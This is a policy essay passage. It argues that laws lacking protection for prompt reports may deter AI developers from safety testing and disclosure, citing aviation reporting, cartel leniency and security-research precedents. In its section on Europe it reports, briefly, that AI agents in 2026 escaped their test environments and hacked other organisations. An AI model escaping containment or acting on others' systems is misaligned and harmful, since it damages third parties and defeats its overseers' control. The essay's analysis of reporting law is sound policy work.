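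Legislators can also require safety testing. Under the EU AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, partly by trying to make them misbehave. Even where no statute requires such testing, *Operational Agency* treats it as the industry's standard of care, so a developer that skipped it would struggle to argue that it had been careful.

### A developer's choices under three offences

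Suppose a company has trained a model that would earn $200 million, and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the model has a banned trait. A perfectly accurate test costs $1 million. A conviction would cost the company $10 billion. If it releases a model that has the trait, the state has a 10 percent chance of finding out. If it tests the model, finds the trait and deletes the model without reporting the result, there is a 2 percent chance that the result leaks and leads to a conviction. If it reports the result without legal protection, the chance of conviction is 50 percent.

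Under a recklessness offence, releasing the model untested has an expected cost of

10% × 10% × $10 billion = $100 million.

Testing and quietly deleting a bad model costs

$1 million + 10% × ($200 million + 2% × $10 billion) = $41 million.

The table gives the expected cost of each choice, in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Knowledge offence | Recklessness offence | Recklessness offence, with protection for prompt reports |
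|---|---|---|---|
| Release without testing | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Test, and quietly delete a bad model | 41 | 41 | 41 |
| Test, and report a bad model | 521 | 521 | 21 |

The company doesn't test if the offence requires knowledge. If recklessness is enough, it tests but hides a bad result unless the law protects prompt reports. When it hides the result, other developers who might be making the same mistake can't learn from it.

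In this example, a milder penalty would make things worse because the company would skip the test. If a conviction cost $1 billion, releasing the model untested would have an expected cost of $10 million under the recklessness offence, while testing and reporting would cost $21 million even with full protection.

The company also has to trust the promise of protection. It prefers reporting to hiding only if the chance that the promise fails is lower than the chance that the secret leaks. In the example, a 2 percent chance that the promise fails makes hiding just as attractive as reporting, whatever the size of the penalty.

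### What pilots report to NASA

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), another airline's crew had made the same mistake there six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had told only its own pilots about it.

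The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which disciplines pilots, started a safety reporting scheme in 1975, but few people used it because they distrusted the agency. In April 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, began collecting the reports instead, and their number rose about tenfold (Eisenbraun, 1980, *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The FAA had already offered to waive penalties in 1975, so the move to NASA probably explains much of the increase.

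An older scheme is better evidence that immunity matters. In 1968 the FAA began collecting reports of near misses between aircraft and promised not to punish those who sent them. It withdrew the promise after about a year. Reports then fell dramatically, and the FAA ended the scheme in 1971.

Under the current terms, set out in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the person who reported it or suspend her licence if she meets four conditions:

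- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- She can prove that she sent the report within 10 days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA removes names before it adds a report to its database, but it passes on reports of crimes and accidents with the names attached. NASA says it had never exposed a reporter's identity by the time it had received 1.4 million reports. It had received more than 2.3 million by April 2026.

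Immunity also hindered enforcement. In 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to abolish it. He said it had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the agency completed 324. He also complained that one airline gave its pilots blank forms and told them to file a report whenever they might have come close to a violation. Congressman John Burton replied that about 28 percent of the blocked cases had failed because the FAA did not check NASA's records in time.

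The two sides compromised. From 1979, a report protected only the person who filed it, rather than everyone involved in the incident. The system survived this change, and grew from about 5,000 reports a year in the late 1970s to 106,087 in 2023, although more air traffic and online forms must explain part of the growth.

An increase in reports does not prove that flying became safer, but some reports clearly helped remove dangers. Near Las Vegas, for example, controllers had cleared a pilot to descend to 3,500 feet where the safe minimum was 4,800 feet. His report was the second of its kind, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA alerted it.

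Copying aviation's waiver into AI law would protect hardly anyone from the penalty they fear most. The waiver covers fines and suspensions but excludes crimes, and the Sanders and Casar bill would make possessing a model with a banned trait a crime.

### Amnesty for the first cartel member to confess

American competition law does offer immunity from prison sentences, which can now reach 10 years for executives who fix prices. The Justice Department introduced a leniency programme for companies in 1978, but it achieved little until 1993, when the department began to guarantee immunity to the first applicant. Applications then rose sharply, according to *Catch Em If You Can* (2025). The guarantee also covers the company's current employees if they admit their part and cooperate.

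The programme works by making each cartel member afraid that another will confess first. Suppose a firm faces a $1 billion fine and a 5 percent chance that the state will discover its cartel on its own, so its expected fine is $50 million. If there is also a 20 percent chance that its partner confesses first, the chance of punishment rises to 24 percent (1 − 0.95 × 0.8) and the expected fine rises to $240 million.

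Researchers cannot easily tell whether leniency reduced price-fixing, because they can count only the cartels that the state discovers. If 100 cartels exist and the state finds 10 percent of them a year, it discovers 10. If leniency doubles the detection rate, discoveries rise to 20. If discoveries later fall below 10 at that higher rate, fewer than 50 cartels remain. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, looked for this pattern in 20 years of American cases. Discoveries rose after the 1993 leniency reform and then fell below their earlier level, which suggests that the reform improved both detection and deterrence.

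Leniency programmes may help detect fewer cartels than they appear to. Marx, Mezzetti and Marshall estimated in 2015 that 80 to 90 percent of American leniency applications came after the Justice Department had opened an investigation. Steffen Brenner's 2009 study of the European Union's 1996 leniency programme did not find a similar fall in the number of cartels.

In a laboratory experiment, Le Coq, Spagnolo and their colleagues found that when the first participant to report received immunity, a high fine deterred cartels even if the authorities could not detect them without a report. Participants seemed to fear betrayal by their partners. In this setting, a severe penalty made protected reporting more effective.

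But immunity from one authority may not be enough to persuade a company to confess. Leniency applications fell by 65 percent worldwide between 2015 and 2021, according to Linklaters' *Leniency is back*. A common theory is that companies that confess now face more lawsuits from their customers. Ginsburg and Cheng, in *The Decline in U.S. Criminal Antitrust Cases*, suggested that large fines in several countries may have made confessing in any one of them less attractive. An AI developer that confessed to an American regulator could still face a European fine and claims from victims.

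Unlike a cartel member, a developer also has no partner who might confess first. Its own staff are the most likely to expose it, perhaps along with its cloud provider or outside testers.

### Security researchers and the 2022 charging policy

People who look for flaws in other people's software can break the main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which carries up to 10 years in prison for some first offences. In May 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, meaning accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm.

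In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring hacking charges over good-faith security research. There is little evidence of what this policy achieved. Prosecutors seem to have charged few genuine researchers before then, so a count of prosecutions would reveal little about its effect. In a survey published in 2016 by a working group convened by the US Commerce Department, 60 percent of researchers said the threat of legal action might stop them from working with a software maker to disclose a flaw. But that threat often came from companies' lawyers, and the policy binds neither them nor state prosecutors. A later administration could also withdraw it.

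*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a similar protection for people who test AI models in good faith. Testers would have to follow published rules, disclose flaws responsibly and not misuse sensitive information. Developers would also be barred from suspending the accounts of testers who meet these conditions. Developers could promise most of this protection by contract before any law required it, but a contract cannot stop a prosecutor from charging an outside tester with possessing a banned model. Only Congress or the Justice Department could remove that risk.

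### Europe's response to the 2026 disclosures

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the European Commission's AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after the companies disclosed that AI agents had left their test environments and hacked other organisations. The Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

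On December 4, Newpost's *Bloomberg* (2026) relayed a report that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings as early as that month. Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that their agents were part of exempt research. The Commission could answer that an agent operating on someone else's computers is in the real world, whatever its developer intended. It could also point out that developers of the most powerful models must manage risks that arise from development itself.

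If the exemption covers these incidents, the law does not apply to some of the most dangerous experiments, but if it does not cover them, companies may run fewer realistic tests or describe their results more vaguely.

Other developers will also notice how the Commission treats companies that came forward. When national authorities set fines under the Act for breaches involving AI systems, they must consider whether the company itself reported the breach. The rules for fining developers of general-purpose models do not list this factor, though the Commission could take it into account. If it fines the two companies heavily without crediting their disclosures, a competitor might reasonably decide to keep its next incident quiet. The victims might have exposed these incidents anyway, so the Commission may doubt that the disclosures deserve much credit.

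### What reporting and whistleblower rules protect

Of the seven jurisdictions that Casper et al. compared, only the European Union had enacted a duty to report AI incidents as of February 2025. California has since enacted SB 53, which requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state can keep these reports out of public records, but the law gives no immunity to a developer that reports its own violation.

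Whistleblower rules protect people from their employers. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for managing the most severe risks if they report a serious danger. Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. But if the researcher reported her own tool, these rules would protect only her job. Prosecutors could still charge her and use her report as evidence.

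Whistleblower protection can even discourage testing if the company itself isn't protected when it reports a bad result. In the earlier example, suppose whistleblower protection raises the chance that a hidden result leaks and leads to a conviction from 2 to 10 percent. The expected cost of testing and quietly deleting a bad model then rises from $41 million to $121 million, compared with $100 million for releasing the model untested. The company therefore stops testing, unless its staff would also expose the missing test. If the law protected companies that report promptly, the company would test and report.

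### The penalty or the missing protection?

The lack of protected reporting probably discourages safety testing and accident reports more than severe penalties do. The near-miss scheme collapsed when the FAA withdrew its promise of immunity, and cartel members came forward when the Justice Department strengthened its own promise. A change in penalties was not the obvious cause in either case. Evidence from cyber insurance also suggests that companies hide findings even when they risk only money.

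Protection does not have to mean complete forgiveness. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, favoured high penalties that fall for companies that monitor their staff and report violations, but leave those companies paying for the harm they cause. Let S be the penalty for a hidden violation, p the chance that the state discovers it, and R the penalty after a report. A company reports if

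R < pS.

If S is $10 billion and p is 20 percent, R can be as high as $2 billion. If S is $1 million, the maximum penalty for a first violation in California and New York, R must be below $200,000 with the same p. With so small a penalty, even complete forgiveness is worth little to a company that fears bad publicity.

Severe prison sentences are harder than fines to combine with reporting, because a conviction cannot be partly reduced the way a fine can. An engineer would need a firm promise that prosecutors would not charge her for anything she reported honestly and promptly. Legislators could deny that promise to anyone who broke the law deliberately, and could limit how often anyone can use it, as the FAA does. Otherwise a company could keep building banned systems and avoid prosecution by reporting each one.

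A vague law makes such a promise more valuable. If reporting were safe, the researcher could send in her measurement and ask whether it counted as "greatly", just as pilots file reports when they are unsure. The regulator would then learn which borderline tools people were building and could write a clearer rule. Until the new department in the Sanders and Casar bill opened, an existing agency would have to receive the reports, preferably one that does not prosecute.
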